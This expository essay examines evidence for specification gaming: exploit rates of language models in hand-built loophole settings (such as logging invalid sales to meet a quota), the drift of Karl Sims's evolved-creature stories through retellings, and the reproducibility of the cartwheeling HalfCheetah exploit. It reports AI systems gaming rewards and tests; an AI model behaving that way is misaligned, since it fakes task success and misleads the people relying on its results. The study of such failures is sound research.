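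Counting every attempt also makes runs without specification gaming informative, whereas the master list would omit them. In a setting where the model must meet a sales quota, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran the same prompt 100 times for each result. If a model logged invalid sales to reach its quota in 5 of 100 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval, by their method, would be about 2 to 11 per cent. If it never did so, the interval would be 0 to about 4 per cent.

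All seven models exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and the two Claude models the lowest. Unlike a list, the suite also allows a comparison of models before and after further training by reinforcement learning to reason at length. In four such pairs, the exploit rate was between 32 and 170 per cent higher after the training. A hypothetical rate of 10 per cent, for example, would rise to between about 13 and 27 per cent.

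The cause of this increase is uncertain. The researchers note that the earlier models had more trouble making progress in some of the complicated settings, where a model must be able to do the task before it can cheat. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater competence rather than a stronger tendency to exploit. They also couldn't tell how much the leading models were repeating tricks that had earned them rewards in training.

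These rates come from a known number of runs, but the settings are hand-picked and each was built to contain a loophole, so an exploit rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that a fifth of ordinary tasks end in an exploit. The designers could also count only the exploits they knew about in advance. That would be a serious limit with gaits like Krčah's somersaults, which he recognised only by watching.

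## How a report changes as it is retold

Retellings of Karl Sims's virtual creatures span three decades, and readers can still check them against two papers he published in 1994. Sims bred bodies made of rectangular blocks, along with the circuits that controlled their joints. He typically started with 300 creatures, kept the best fifth of each generation as parents and continued for 50 to 100 generations. His four-minute film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows some of the results, including creatures that swim, jump and compete with one another.

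In the first paper, Sims says he scored walkers on their speed and ignored vertical movement. He writes that it "can be necessary" to stop creatures from reaching high speeds by falling over, but he doesn't say that any creature did this. He also warns that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that lets energy into the simulation. He calls this a lazy and "often amusing" way to debug a simulator, which suggests that he had seen it happen, but he doesn't describe a case.

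In the second paper, two creatures compete for control of a cube. Sims let each body collapse under gravity before the contest and made taller creatures start further from the cube. He writes that this helps prevent them from winning by falling onto it, but again he doesn't report that any creature won that way.

### Why falling pays

Treat a tall creature as a toppling pole of height h, as in the earlier example of Ha's long-legged walker. The centre of mass starts above the foot and ends half the pole's length ahead of it. Over a ten-second test, the pole's average forward speed is

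(h ÷ 2) ÷ 10 = h ÷ 20 metres per second.

A 2-metre pole averages 0.1 metres per second and a 20-metre pole averages 1 metre per second, without taking a step. (The speeds in the earlier example are higher because they are measured at the tip of the pole and count only the time it spends falling.) A pole that starts at the same slight lean as in that example can be about 120 metres tall and still finish falling within ten seconds, so extra height keeps raising the score far beyond any sensible size.

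Most randomly generated bodies probably hardly move at first, so even a 2-metre tower could rank among the best 60 of 300. After that, every mutation that adds 10 centimetres of height raises the score by 0.005 metres per second. A leg is much harder to evolve, because it may be useless until several joints coordinate. If a falling tower has enough momentum to turn another 90 degrees and end upright but upside down, its centre of mass travels another h ÷ 2 and the score doubles.

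Sims's precaution removes the reward for height. Before timing a walker, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass had dropped as low as it would go. A level, frictionless floor can only push upwards, so the centre of mass falls straight down and gains no forward distance.

### How a precaution became an event

In 1999, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles wrote in *The Power of Simulation* that some of the creatures grew exceptionally tall and controlled the cube by falling onto it before their opponents could reach it. She cites the page where Sims explains his precaution, but he doesn't report there that any creature had used the strategy.

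Hayles also changes the remedy. Sims pushed each creature into a wedge-shaped space under a slanting plane, where a taller body would touch the plane further from the cube. Hayles first describes this as a formula that took height into account, and later in the same essay as a limit on how tall the creatures could get. A height limit would have excluded tall bodies, but Sims let them compete and reduced their advantage.

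Hayles may still be right that creatures fell onto the cube, since researchers often write a precaution like this after seeing the problem. Sims also gave extra weight to a swimmer's speed at the end of the test, to favour steady swimming over a single push, and that precaution certainly addresses a real problem. Taylor and Massey rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Some of their swimmers gave one push and coasted to a halt, and populations still often got stuck with such swimmers when Taylor and Massey gave the final phase more weight. This makes Hayles's version more plausible, but it isn't evidence that Sims saw a creature fall onto the cube.

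Hayles tells a second story, about creatures that grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulation conserved momentum. She then quotes Sims's general warning about bugs, with a page number, so a reader could easily assume that the page describes these creatures. The paddling creatures in Sims's paper are ordinary swimmers that push against the water, so the self-hitting ones must have come from another source or from a misunderstanding.

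A commenter on LessWrong later quoted Sims's sentence about falling over and added from memory that the winners in the first version of the software had been very tall creatures that fell towards the target. The commenter marked the addition with "ISTR" (I seem to recall), so readers could tell it from the quotation. A reply in the same discussion confirmed the memory by quoting Hayles.

The reply added no new eyewitness account of the falling, although it looks like a source for the claim. Hayles was writing about the cube contest, and her only stated source was Sims's description of his precaution. Apart from the commenter's own memory, everything about falling in the two comments comes from passages in which Sims doesn't say that it happened.

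### What Sims added in 2018

Sims gave a clear first-hand account 24 years after the papers, when he co-authored the collection by Lehman and colleagues. It includes the story of the tall, rigid walkers and reports that some somersaulted to travel further. Sims had not described this behaviour at the time, but the 1994 paper describes the same remedy as this account, which supports his memory.

The collection also describes swimmers that gained energy by quickly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to the Euler method, a simple way to calculate motion, which they say Sims "first used". In the 1994 paper, Sims reports using the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which is more accurate and shortens the time step when its estimated error grows too large. The paper therefore seems to describe the simulator after he had repaired it.

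In its basic form, the Euler method moves each part as if its speed and the force on it stayed constant throughout a time step. Suppose that a body part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, f times a second. Its energy should stay the same, but each step of the Euler method multiplies it by

1 + (2π × f × time step)².

With a time step of 0.001 seconds, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy every second. A part that twitches ten times a second gains about 0.4 per cent at every step, so after one second, or 1,000 steps, it has about 50 times its starting energy. Drag from the water would absorb some of this, but the difference in energy gain explains why fast twitching was so much more effective than slow swimming.

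In the third story, creatures bred for jumping knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Hayles's paddles may be a version of the same exploit. When two parts of one body collide, the forces between them are equal and opposite, so the body's total momentum doesn't change. A collision that launches the body therefore violates conservation of momentum, the principle that Hayles mentions. But the accounts differ on the task and the shape of the limbs, and they could describe separate bugs. If they describe the same one, the story was already in print in 1999, which gives Sims's later memory some support.

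The falling creatures also appear in a video, but it isn't clear who made it. The clip is in the same YouTube playlist as Krčah's somersaulting poles and a clip of Cheney's soft robots that Lehman and colleagues link to. This mix suggests that someone compiled the playlist for the collection from the work of several teams, so the falling clip isn't necessarily Krčah's. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether it is Sims's original footage or a later re-creation.

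Sims's falling creatures count as "recorded" if he made the clip. If another researcher made it to illustrate the story, Sims's case is only "testified". But if that researcher evolved a falling creature independently, the clip would show that the gait can be reproduced. The twitching swimmers and the self-hitting jumpers are "testified" no matter who made the clip.

### The wrong original source

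*Specification Gaming Examples* gives "Sims, 1994" as the original source for all three exploits. The linked paper includes a precaution against the first but does not describe the other two. The entries also give the paper's title as *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, but Hayles cites it as *Evolving Virtual Creatures*. The listed title is that of the film, so a reader who searches for it may find the film instead of the paper.

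Crediting later testimony to an earlier paper makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The citation "Sims, 1994" suggests that Sims reported the twitching soon after he saw it, but the source is a recollection published 24 years later. The wrong credit can also make a true report look false. Someone who opens the 1994 paper and finds a different method of calculating motion and no twitching swimmers might reasonably conclude that somebody made them up.

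### Clapping, rounding errors and the can-can

Weeks after the collection came out, Janelle Shane retold some of its stories in *When algorithms surprise us* (2018), a post on her humorous blog AI Weirdness, and recommended the collection to her readers. The table compares three versions of the exploits.

| Exploit | Lehman and colleagues | AI Weirdness | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
|---|---|---|---|
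| Falling | Creatures scored on average speed grow tall and fall over | A robot meant to travel fast builds itself into a tower and falls | Creatures bred for speed grow tall and fall over |
| Twitching | Errors from the Euler method accumulate | Rounding errors supply extra energy | Unspecified simulator errors accumulate |
| Colliding parts | Corners of two parts touch in a certain way | Jumpers crash two body parts together, under the heading "Clap to fly" | Creatures get free energy by clapping body parts together |

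The list credits both Shane and the collection for the clapping creatures. The word "clapping" probably comes from Shane, since Lehman and colleagues don't use it in their account of the jumpers. It makes the story easier to remember but leaves out that the creatures knocked corners together, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce the exploit. A person who read only the list would probably start by knocking flat surfaces together.

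Shane's retelling changes the cause to rounding errors. A computer rounds because it stores a limited number of digits, so storing more digits would reduce the error. The Euler method would still add energy even if the computer stored every digit exactly, and reducing that gain requires a shorter time step or a better method. Shane may have picked up the idea from Sims, whose 1994 warning mentions round-off errors. The twitching exploits a simulator error under both explanations, so the general lesson still holds, but a programmer who followed Shane's would try the wrong fix.

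Shane also changes the details of Krčah's jumping poles. In the original account, the first score measured the height of the centre of gravity, and after the rule change the creatures somersaulted. In her version, the first score measured the height of the tallest block, and after the rule change the robot kicked a long leg into the air as if dancing the can-can. These changes don't matter if the point is that both scores had loopholes, because a tower does well under either version of the first score, and a high kick would exploit the second as a somersault does.

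A small omission could distort a report more. Krčah's second score followed the height of the block that *started* lowest. Sims's 1994 paper suggests scoring jumps by the height of the creature's lowest part, which most naturally means whichever part is lowest at that moment. Under that reading, one of Krčah's poles would score almost nothing when it swings its foot into the air, because its head is then on or near the ground. A retelling that shortened Krčah's rule to "the height of the lowest block" would therefore describe a score that his somersaulting poles could not have exploited.

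Shane classes the falling towers as bending the rules and separates them from the exploits that depend on errors in the simulation. This keeps the most important distinction in the original. But she introduces the twitching swimmers with "in one simulation" and the clapping jumpers with "in another simulation", without naming Sims. Her readers could easily count the falling, twitching and clapping creatures as discoveries by three independent teams, although all three stories depend on Sims's account.

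She had known stories like these long before the collection appeared. In an interview with the magazine Penumbric, she recalls a 2002 lecture at Michigan State University about algorithms that solved problems in strange ways. Some of her wording may therefore come from earlier spoken versions, though she doesn't say in her post which stories, if any, she had already heard.

*Artificial stupidity*, a Physics World review of the book Shane later wrote, changes the story again. The goal has become moving from A to B, and the robot may grow to "an equivalent height" and fall over. Under this rule a robot gains nothing by growing taller than the distance to B, whereas Sims's score had no such limit. The reviewer also writes that an AI with this task is "extremely likely to cheat". This change matters more than the new goal, because it turns a story about what can happen into a claim about what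 usually happens. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many runs produced fallers, so their account doesn't support any claim about frequency.

### Changes of cause, date and method

Researchers also introduce errors when they retell these stories. One evolutionary biologist heard Dusan Misevic, an organiser of the collection, speak at a conference in August 2018. In a post titled *The creative evolution of digital organisms*, the biologist recommends the collection and correctly explains that Sims's creatures used their initial potential energy, but wrongly says that they were exploiting "a bug in the physics engine".

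This version changes the cause and therefore the lesson. If a bug had let creatures score well by falling, Sims could have fixed the simulator and kept his scoring rule. But falling scores well under perfect physics too, so he had to change the test. Lehman and colleagues list the falling creatures under badly chosen scores and put the twitching swimmers in a separate section on software bugs. By calling the fall a bug, the biologist removed the distinction that the example illustrates. Shane changed more of the details but got the cause right.

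In a table of examples, the wiki page *Reward Hacking* misdates the falling creatures to 2018, when the collection appeared. Sims published his precaution in 1994, so his creatures must be at least 24 years older. The page also gives the goal as maximum distance instead of speed. This change is harmless because the creature with the highest average speed over a fixed ten seconds also travels furthest.

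The wrong year could lead readers to assume that the creatures were a product of modern machine learning, because the other dated rows run from 2013 to 2025 and include recent robots and a large language model. The correct year would also better fit the page's claim that reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated, since falling over is a much cruder exploit than rewriting a program's timer, which the page lists under 2025.

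Another row in the same table describes walking robots in reinforcement learning simulations that "exploited physics engine bugs", and gives the year as "Various". It names no robot, researcher or simulator, so readers can't tell whether it summarises several real reinforcement learning cases or relabels evolved creatures such as Sims's twitching swimmers and Cheney's soft robots. On the evidence scale used here, the row ranks below a retold anecdote because it doesn't identify a traceable case.

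Even careful policy writing can blur the distinction between training methods. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, gives examples of machine learning systems that satisfy their objectives in unwanted ways, including simulated robots that learned to move in physically impossible ways by "wiggling" up walls or "surfing" on boxes. The robots that wiggled up walls are the evolved characters from the 2005 game NERO. Those that surfed on boxes are agents in a 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, which the master list describes as trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The brief combines these experiments in one example, although they used different methods and simulators.

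This is less serious than the swapped cause, because many people count the evolution of neural networks as machine learning, and the endnote leads to the right sources. Rudner and Toner's argument would also hold without the wall-wigglers. They go on to say that exploits of simulator bugs usually become obvious before a system goes into use, and that policymakers should worry more about subtler failures.

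A blurred method would do more harm in a retelling of Sims's own story, because a learner with a fixed body cannot grow tall.

### The mushrooms and the tanks

Retellers sometimes add a consequence that nobody reported. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) retells Sims's story accurately, keeping the evolutionary algorithm, the goal of speed and the tall creatures. But it changes another story from the Lehman collection, one that had already been changed once in the master list.

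Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment on how neural networks can learn something new without forgetting what they already know. The networks had to learn which objects were safe to eat, and the researchers chose the safe ones at random in each generation. The researchers always alternated safe and poisonous objects, so some networks evolved to expect the opposite of the last result. These networks got every answer right while ignoring what the object was. The researchers then randomised the order, which solved the problem.

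*Specification Gaming Examples* turns this into a task of telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and the row mentions "input images". Readers would naturally picture a program that identifies real mushrooms from photographs. The writer at Hackaday calls it an AI trained to identify toxic mushrooms and adds that it was unreliable in the real world. In the original account there was no real-world test, because the simulation randomly set whether an object was poisonous.

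Each writer made the story a little easier to follow, but the final version supports a different conclusion. The researchers had found a flaw in their experiment and fixed it. In the final version, a dangerous tool looked reliable in the laboratory and failed in use. That failure didn't happen, so the story isn't evidence of harm from a deployed system.

The added ending also makes the mushroom story resemble the legend of the tank-recognising neural network, which supposedly learned to recognise the weather instead. In both, a network succeeds by using an accidental pattern in its examples and fails when people rely on it. A writer who knows that plot could easily add the ending without noticing.

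Gwern Branwen found that the tank legend probably has no real event behind it. The mushroom story, however, can be traced to an identifiable experiment and to researchers who signed an account of it, and the story of the falling creatures can be traced to Sims. Errors in later retellings don't weaken those first-hand accounts, so someone who finds such errors should correct the retelling instead of rejecting the case.

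The number of retellings doesn't help separate a real case from a legend. If an original account has a 10 per cent chance of being false and nine writers copy it, the chance that all ten versions are false is still 10 per cent. Only independent witnesses would lower it, as in the earlier calculation for the nine experimenters or teams on the master list. Before counting several articles as support for an exploit gait, a reader therefore needs to check how many depend on the same witness.

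## Runs that outsiders can repeat

An outsider who repeats a run sees the result firsthand, which adds evidence that another retelling would not. Whether a rerun is possible depends mostly on what the original researchers saved.

### What a rerun needs

| What to release | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Training code and its settings | Another program for the same algorithm may learn differently |
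| Task version | The body, the reward or the rule for ending an episode may have changed |
| Physics engine release | The same task may return different forces |
| The reward as the program computed it | The published formula may omit a change or a bug |
| Seeds, with the number of runs | An outsider can't tell a rare gait from a failed rerun |
| The saved policy | The gait may never turn up again |

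*GEP-PG* (2018), which compares ways for a learning algorithm to explore, reports the well-known problem that two programs can give different results even with the same hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training). It cites Henderson and colleagues, who had proposed a standard way to evaluate these algorithms. To avoid this problem, it uses Henderson's code for every variant of one algorithm.

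Using the same random seed may not be enough to reproduce a training run. Computers round every sum, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in about the sixteenth decimal place, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Suppose that two runs with the same seed differ by 10⁻¹⁶ and that the difference doubles every ten steps, because a body hitting the floor magnifies small errors. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more, but after 53 doublings, or 530 steps, the difference would be about 1 and the runs would have little in common.

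If the seed doesn't bring the gait back, the outsider has to keep training new policies and hope. For a gait that appears in a share p of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once is

log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of seeing a gait at least once, an outsider needs 14 training runs if it appears in a fifth of them, 59 if it appears in one in twenty and 299 if it appears in one in a hundred. With a saved policy, the outsider can skip training and watch one episode. An exact replay also requires the starting pose or the seed that fixed it, because the Farama Foundation's MuJoCo tasks randomize the starting pose.

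### The cartwheeling cheetah

The best-documented exploit gait in reinforcement learning is probably "Half Cheetah spinning", as the master list calls it. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) reported it in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Nathan Lambert, whose social media post brought the case to the list, is the fourth of the paper's eight authors, so his post was a first-hand account.

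The learning algorithm, called PETS, has no policy network. It works in a loop:

1. Several neural networks learn from earlier attempts to predict how the body will move.
2. Before each action, a planner draws about 500 random sequences of actions, each about 30 steps long, and uses the networks to predict their rewards.
3. The planner keeps the best tenth, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this about five times.
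4. The body performs the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again.

A human expert had chosen these numbers as defaults, and Zhang and colleagues let a computer search for better ones. They tuned three settings for training the networks and five for the planner, in separate searches. Each agent had 300 attempts of 1,000 steps. The simplest search tried 40 random combinations of settings, for a total of 12 million steps.

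Another search method, population-based training, improves the settings while the agents learn. After every five attempts, it replaces the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the copies' settings. Some agents stopped running and began to cartwheel. The top five agents averaged around 50,000 points when this method tuned the network settings, whereas most agents from the random search over planner settings scored around 10,000.

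*GEP-PG* gives the usual HalfCheetah reward, which makes it possible to turn these scores into speeds:

reward per step = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the six squared torques).

The second term can subtract at most 0.6 per step. A score of 50,000 over 1,000 steps therefore means an average speed of 50 to 50.6 metres per second, or about 180 kilometres per hour. The ordinary runners averaged about 10 metres per second.

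This conversion assumes that Zhang and colleagues used the standard reward. They call the task HalfCheetah-v3 but list 18 sensed numbers, while the standard task has 17. The extra one may be the cheetah's horizontal position, which the standard task leaves out. An outsider who loads HalfCheetah-v3 with its default settings may therefore get a slightly different task.

### Whether the speed broke the simulator or the reverse

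Some cheetahs went so fast that the simulation failed with an overflow, meaning that a number grew too large for the program to handle. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) quote an example of the warnings MuJoCo logged. It reports a "huge value" in an acceleration at 40.42 simulated seconds, about four-fifths of the way through a standard 50-second episode.

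The accounts differ on whether the gait exploited a loophole in the reward and then crashed the simulator, or exploited a bug in the simulator. Lambert and colleagues write that chained cartwheels built up so much speed that the simulator couldn't keep up. In a caption, Zhang and colleagues write that the algorithm discovered a bug that lets the forward speed rise to infinity.

Both could be right at different speeds. A slow cartwheel doesn't require faulty physics, because the task rewards speed in any posture and, as *GEP-PG* notes, a HalfCheetah episode ends only after 1,000 steps, so a fall isn't penalised in itself. At higher speeds the physics becomes doubtful. The engine computes HalfCheetah's motion at intervals of 0.01 seconds, so a foot that comes down at 5 metres per second can sink 5 centimetres into the floor before the contact is detected, and can gain energy as the vibrating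 soft robots did. Real motors also lose torque as they spin faster, which the task's fixed torque limits don't reproduce.

Rerunning a saved agent with a shorter time step could give a mixed result. If the cheetah still cartwheeled but reached only 15 metres per second, the gait would be a loophole, and most of the originally recorded speed would be a simulation error. Neither account reports such a test.

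### Why some searches never found the cartwheel

Zhang and colleagues write that "some" tuned agents learned to cartwheel and attribute the highest scores to "a few" of them, but they give no exact count. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because population-based training copies its best agents over others. In a population of 40, it overwrites eight agents every five attempts, so one agent that learned the gait by chance could soon be copied many times, and even 40 cartwheeling agents might come from a single discovery.

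How often the gait appears also depends on the search method. One variant regularly replaces agents that are doing badly with earlier agents that did well. In HalfCheetah, all its agents learned to run fast, but none learned to roll when the search tuned the planner. Zhang and colleagues explain that a cheetah has to stumble and fall before it can learn to cartwheel, and this variant removes the ones that fall. *GEP-PG* had described the same fall as a "gradient cliff" near the optimum, where a cheetah that runs too fast trips and its score collapses, although there were much higher scores beyond that cliff.

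When Zhang and colleagues replaced one agent with a copy of another, they also copied the data from its earlier attempts, along with its networks and settings. Without the data, the top agents' average score fell by 75 per cent in the search over network settings. A drop of that size from 50,000 would leave 12,500, close to the score of an ordinary fast runner. An outsider who wrote a new program from a short summary and left out this step might see few or no cartwheels and wrongly conclude that the original report was false.

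### What an outsider could run today

Zhang has published the code, a file listing the software it needs and a few of the schedules of settings that the searches found. According to the accompanying notes, readers should be able to reproduce the results, but the code may contain problems. The notes don't mention any saved agents.

An outsider trying to repeat the exploit should start with the fixed settings found by the simpler searches. Population-based training produced the record scores during the search, but when Zhang and colleagues retrained agents with the best schedules on five seeds, the schedules with changing settings transferred badly, even to new runs of the same task. On HalfCheetah, the fixed settings did better. Some of the retraining runs reached the overflow again, so the team was able to repeat the exploit. One run takes 300,000 steps, compared with 12 million for a full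 search.

A PETS agent has no policy network to save, so replaying it would require the prediction networks, the planner's settings and the seed for the planner's random draws. Saving a list of the actions would be much simpler. At six torques a step, an episode has 6,000 numbers, which take up 48 kilobytes at full precision. With the starting pose and the same engine release, the list should replay the cartwheel exactly. It is less useful for finding the cause, because the recorded actions can't adjust when someone changes the time step, whereas a planner or policy can.

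Pineda, Amos and colleagues (2021) report a second overflow in *MBRL-Lib*, which describes a software library for model-based reinforcement learning. They ran a similar planner on HalfCheetah-v2 but let it test its plans in the simulator itself instead of in learned networks, and the planner broke the simulator with an overflow error. The problem therefore doesn't require a learned model with errors for the planner to exploit. This isn't an independent reproduction, because Pineda, Lambert and Roberto Calandra worked on both papers. *MBRL-Lib* also doesn't describe the gait as a cartwheel.

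Outsiders can run this experiment without training anything, using the script in Facebook Research's *MBRL-Lib* package. Its example is HalfCheetah-v2, and it has an option to save a video. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) uses a related planner and many processors to plan HalfCheetah's movements in the simulator at close to real time. An outsider could plausibly run dozens of episodes in an afternoon and count the overflows.

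Reproducing the learned version may be harder. Pineda and colleagues had trouble matching the published PETS results, even though some of them had also worked on the tuning research. On HalfCheetah, their PETS agents consistently scored lower than another algorithm, and restoring two features of the original program closed only part of the gap. MBRL Library's *mbrl-gymnasium-benchmarks*, a later public collection of results, has folders for PETS on two robot-arm tasks but not on HalfCheetah.

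No team outside this group of co-authors appears to have published a reproduction of the cartwheel. The case is graded "rerunnable" because the code, the task version and some of the settings are public.

### Contest runners and odd humanoids

The hops, "pigeon jumps" and dives that *Specification Gaming Examples* lists as running gaits come from the 2017 Learning to Run challenge. A contest should be a good source of runs that outsiders can repeat, because every team works with the same body and the organisers score every entry by the same rule. If several teams with different algorithms produced the same hop, the body or the scoring rule would be a more likely cause than any one algorithm.

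Even with a fixed simulator, teams in this kind of contest can usually train with any reward they like, because only the final score counts. If one team adds points for a high head and another for long strides, a hop could exploit a team's own additions rather than the contest's rule. The master list names the gaits but not the teams, their algorithms or how many entries used each gait. To repeat a hop, an outsider would need that team's controller or training reward, as well as the right release of the simulator. The case is "recorded" because there is a video, and there seems to be no independent reproduction.

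Salimans and colleagues trained humanoids that walked sideways and backwards, and Mania and colleagues trained humanoids that hopped or swirled. The training code for both is public. Again, nobody seems to have published an independent count of these gaits, and retraining the humanoids to get one would take more computation than other methods.

Mania and colleagues trained linear policies, so their saved policies would have fit in small text files. A linear policy computes each torque by multiplying each sensed number by a weight and adding up the results. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists 348 sensed numbers and 17 actions for the current version, so a linear policy for it has 348 × 17 = 5,916 weights. If the program rescales its inputs by their average and spread, an outsider also needs the 348 averages and 348 spreads.

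The seed arithmetic also applies to the claim by Salimans and colleagues that their sideways and backwards walkers never appear with TRPO. If a fifth of the runs with their own method produced sideways walkers, and TRPO had the same rate, the chance of seeing none in five TRPO runs would be 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. The chance of seeing none in 14 runs would be 4 per cent.

### The same name for a different task

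HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid have been standard tests for a decade, but they have changed over that time. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* gives their history, and the table covers the versions since 2018.

| Version | First release | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | gym 0.9.5, 2018 | New link to the physics engine, mujoco-py 1.5 or later |
| 3 | gym 0.12.0, 2018 | Users can change the reward and make slight changes to the robot |
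| 4 | gym 0.24 | Official MuJoCo package, 2.2.0 or later; most of those options removed |
| 5 | gymnasium 1.0.0 | More options than before; fixes to friction, contact costs and the bonus for staying healthy |

The friction fix shows how a version can change the meaning of a report. Before version 5, Walker2D's left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and its right foot only 0.9. The hardest a foot can push along the ground before it slips is

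friction coefficient × weight on the foot.

With the walker's whole weight on one foot, friction could accelerate it at up to 1.9 × 9.8 = 18.6 metres per second squared if that foot was the left, but only 8.8 if it was the right. Dragging the right foot also met less than half as much resistance as dragging the left. Both differences favoured pushing with the left leg and letting the right one slide.

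The walker in version 4 may limp because it has adapted to one slippery foot, though someone who filmed it might call the limp a poor local optimum or an exploit of a reward that ignores symmetry. A saved policy would make this easy to check. An outsider could swap the two friction coefficients and retrain from several seeds. If most of the limps changed sides, the difference in friction was the cause. In version 5 both coefficients are 1.9, so a policy that relied on sliding its right foot might trip, and the failed replay would not show whether the original report was true.

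The contact problem in Ant and Humanoid is worse because readers can't detect it from the task version alone. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, on the old Gym issue tracker, users reported that both robots' contact forces were zero with MuJoCo 2.0, and one pointed out that the reward therefore differed from earlier releases. Two papers could both name "Ant-v2" even though their agents were trained on different rewards. The Farama Foundation's page on Ant now recommends a mujoco-py version below 2.0 for Ant-v3 and earlier.

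For Ant, the missing forces probably affect the gait more than the score. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page, which documents another implementation of these tasks, lists 111 sensed numbers for Ant-v3 and 27 for version 4. The other 84 are contact forces. Suppose that the reward limits each of these to between −1 and 1 and charges 0.0005 times the sum of their squares. The charge is then at most

84 × 0.0005 = 0.042 points per step,

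or 42 points in an episode of 1,000 steps. EnvPool gives 6,000 points as the threshold for success, so losing the charge hardly matters. But with the fault, three-quarters of the policy's inputs are always zero, and it can't feel its feet touch the ground. A policy that had learned to use those signals with an older engine might stumble when an outsider replays it with MuJoCo 2.0.

Humanoid's reward includes a penalty on contact forces to discourage hard stamping. The Farama Foundation reports that this penalty was always zero until version 5 fixed it. A reader who saw a humanoid pounding the floor in an earlier version and then looked up the reward formula might conclude that the pounding was worth the penalty, although the program never applied one. A report should therefore include the reward as the program computed it. Logging each term for a single episode would have exposed the zeros.

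The change to the healthy bonus is smaller than it sounds. Earlier versions gave the bonus even on steps where the robot was unhealthy, for example because its torso had sunk too low. In tasks that end as soon as this happens, the mistake affects only the last step. In Walker2D that is 1 point, which is trivial for a walker that stays up for 1,000 steps but a tenth of the bonus for one that falls after ten. The Farama Foundation says the fix makes learning faster. It could therefore change which gaits appear early in training, but it can't explain a sliding gait that scores thousands of points.

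Old versions are also getting harder to run. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, the June 2025 release moved versions 2 and 3 to a separate package because nobody maintains mujoco-py any longer. Anyone repeating the HalfCheetah overflow with the original task has to install that package. Switching to version 4 or 5 is easier, but then if the cartwheel doesn't appear, the new engine could be the reason. Some saved policies won't run after the switch, since a network built for Ant-v3's 111 inputs can't take 27. The engine is also still changing. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) records that release 3.11.0, from July, lets surfaces move beneath a body like a conveyor belt. That shouldn't affect a walker on an ordinary floor, but it changes how the engine handles contacts, which many exploit gaits depend on.

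### How much five seeds can show

Zhang and colleagues used five seeds for their final evaluation, which is too few to say how often a gait occurs.

Suppose that none of five seeds produces a slide. The usual 95 per cent interval includes every rate that would give a result this extreme at least 2.5 per cent of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of no slides is (1 − p)⁵, so the upper limit is

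1 − 0.025^(1/5) = 0.52.

The slide could still occur in half of all runs. If one of the five slides, the lower limit is the rate at which at least one slide would appear 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.975^(1/5) = 0.005.

The upper limit, about 72 per cent, is the rate at which five runs would produce one slide or none 2.5 per cent of the time. So a researcher who sees one slide in five runs can say only that the rate is probably between 0.5 and 72 per cent. The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows with more runs.

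| Seeds | No seed shows the gait | One seed shows it | A fifth of the seeds show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 52% | 0.5 to 72% | 0.5 to 72% |
| 20 | 0 to 17% | 0.1 to 25% | 6 to 44% |
| 100 | 0 to 3.6% | 0.03 to 5.4% | 13 to 29% |

These intervals assume that the runs are independent and that the researcher chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps training until a slide appears and then stops will report a rate that is too high on average. The agents in population-based training aren't independent, because they copy one another.

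Average scores can hide differences in gait between runs. Suppose each cheetah a program trains has an even chance of running for 10,000 points or cartwheeling for 50,000. One laboratory trains five, gets one cartwheeler and reports an average of 18,000. Another also trains five, gets four cartwheelers and reports 42,000. Two such laboratories have an 11 per cent chance of reporting averages at least 24,000 points apart, even with identical code. Each would probably suspect the other of a mistake, but counting how many cheetahs used each gait would explain the difference.

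Recent work already has most of what is needed for such a count. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) describes 21 seeds on HalfCheetah-v4, 11 trained with the SAC algorithm and 10 with PPO, using the default settings of a public software package. The researchers froze the trained policies before testing, so they could also have shared them or sorted them by gait. They excluded five seeds from one analysis because the scores varied too much. That was reasonable for detecting disturbances, but it would be risky in a count of gaits, because a cheetah that sometimes runs and sometimes flips onto its back would have this kind of unstable score.

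Even 21 seeds would allow only a rough comparison of algorithms. Suppose that three of the SAC cheetahs cartwheeled and none of the PPO ones did. If the algorithm made no difference, all three would still fall in the SAC group by chance

(11 × 10 × 9) ÷ (21 × 20 × 19) = 12 per cent

of the time. A claim that only SAC produces cartwheels would need more runs.

Counting also requires a definition that two people would apply the same way. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) trains HalfCheetah to crawl, run normally or run upright by rewarding a torso height of about 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. It labels movements by speed, body angle and the height of each foot. Reports of exploit gaits could use measurements like these instead of words such as "weird" or "unnatural".

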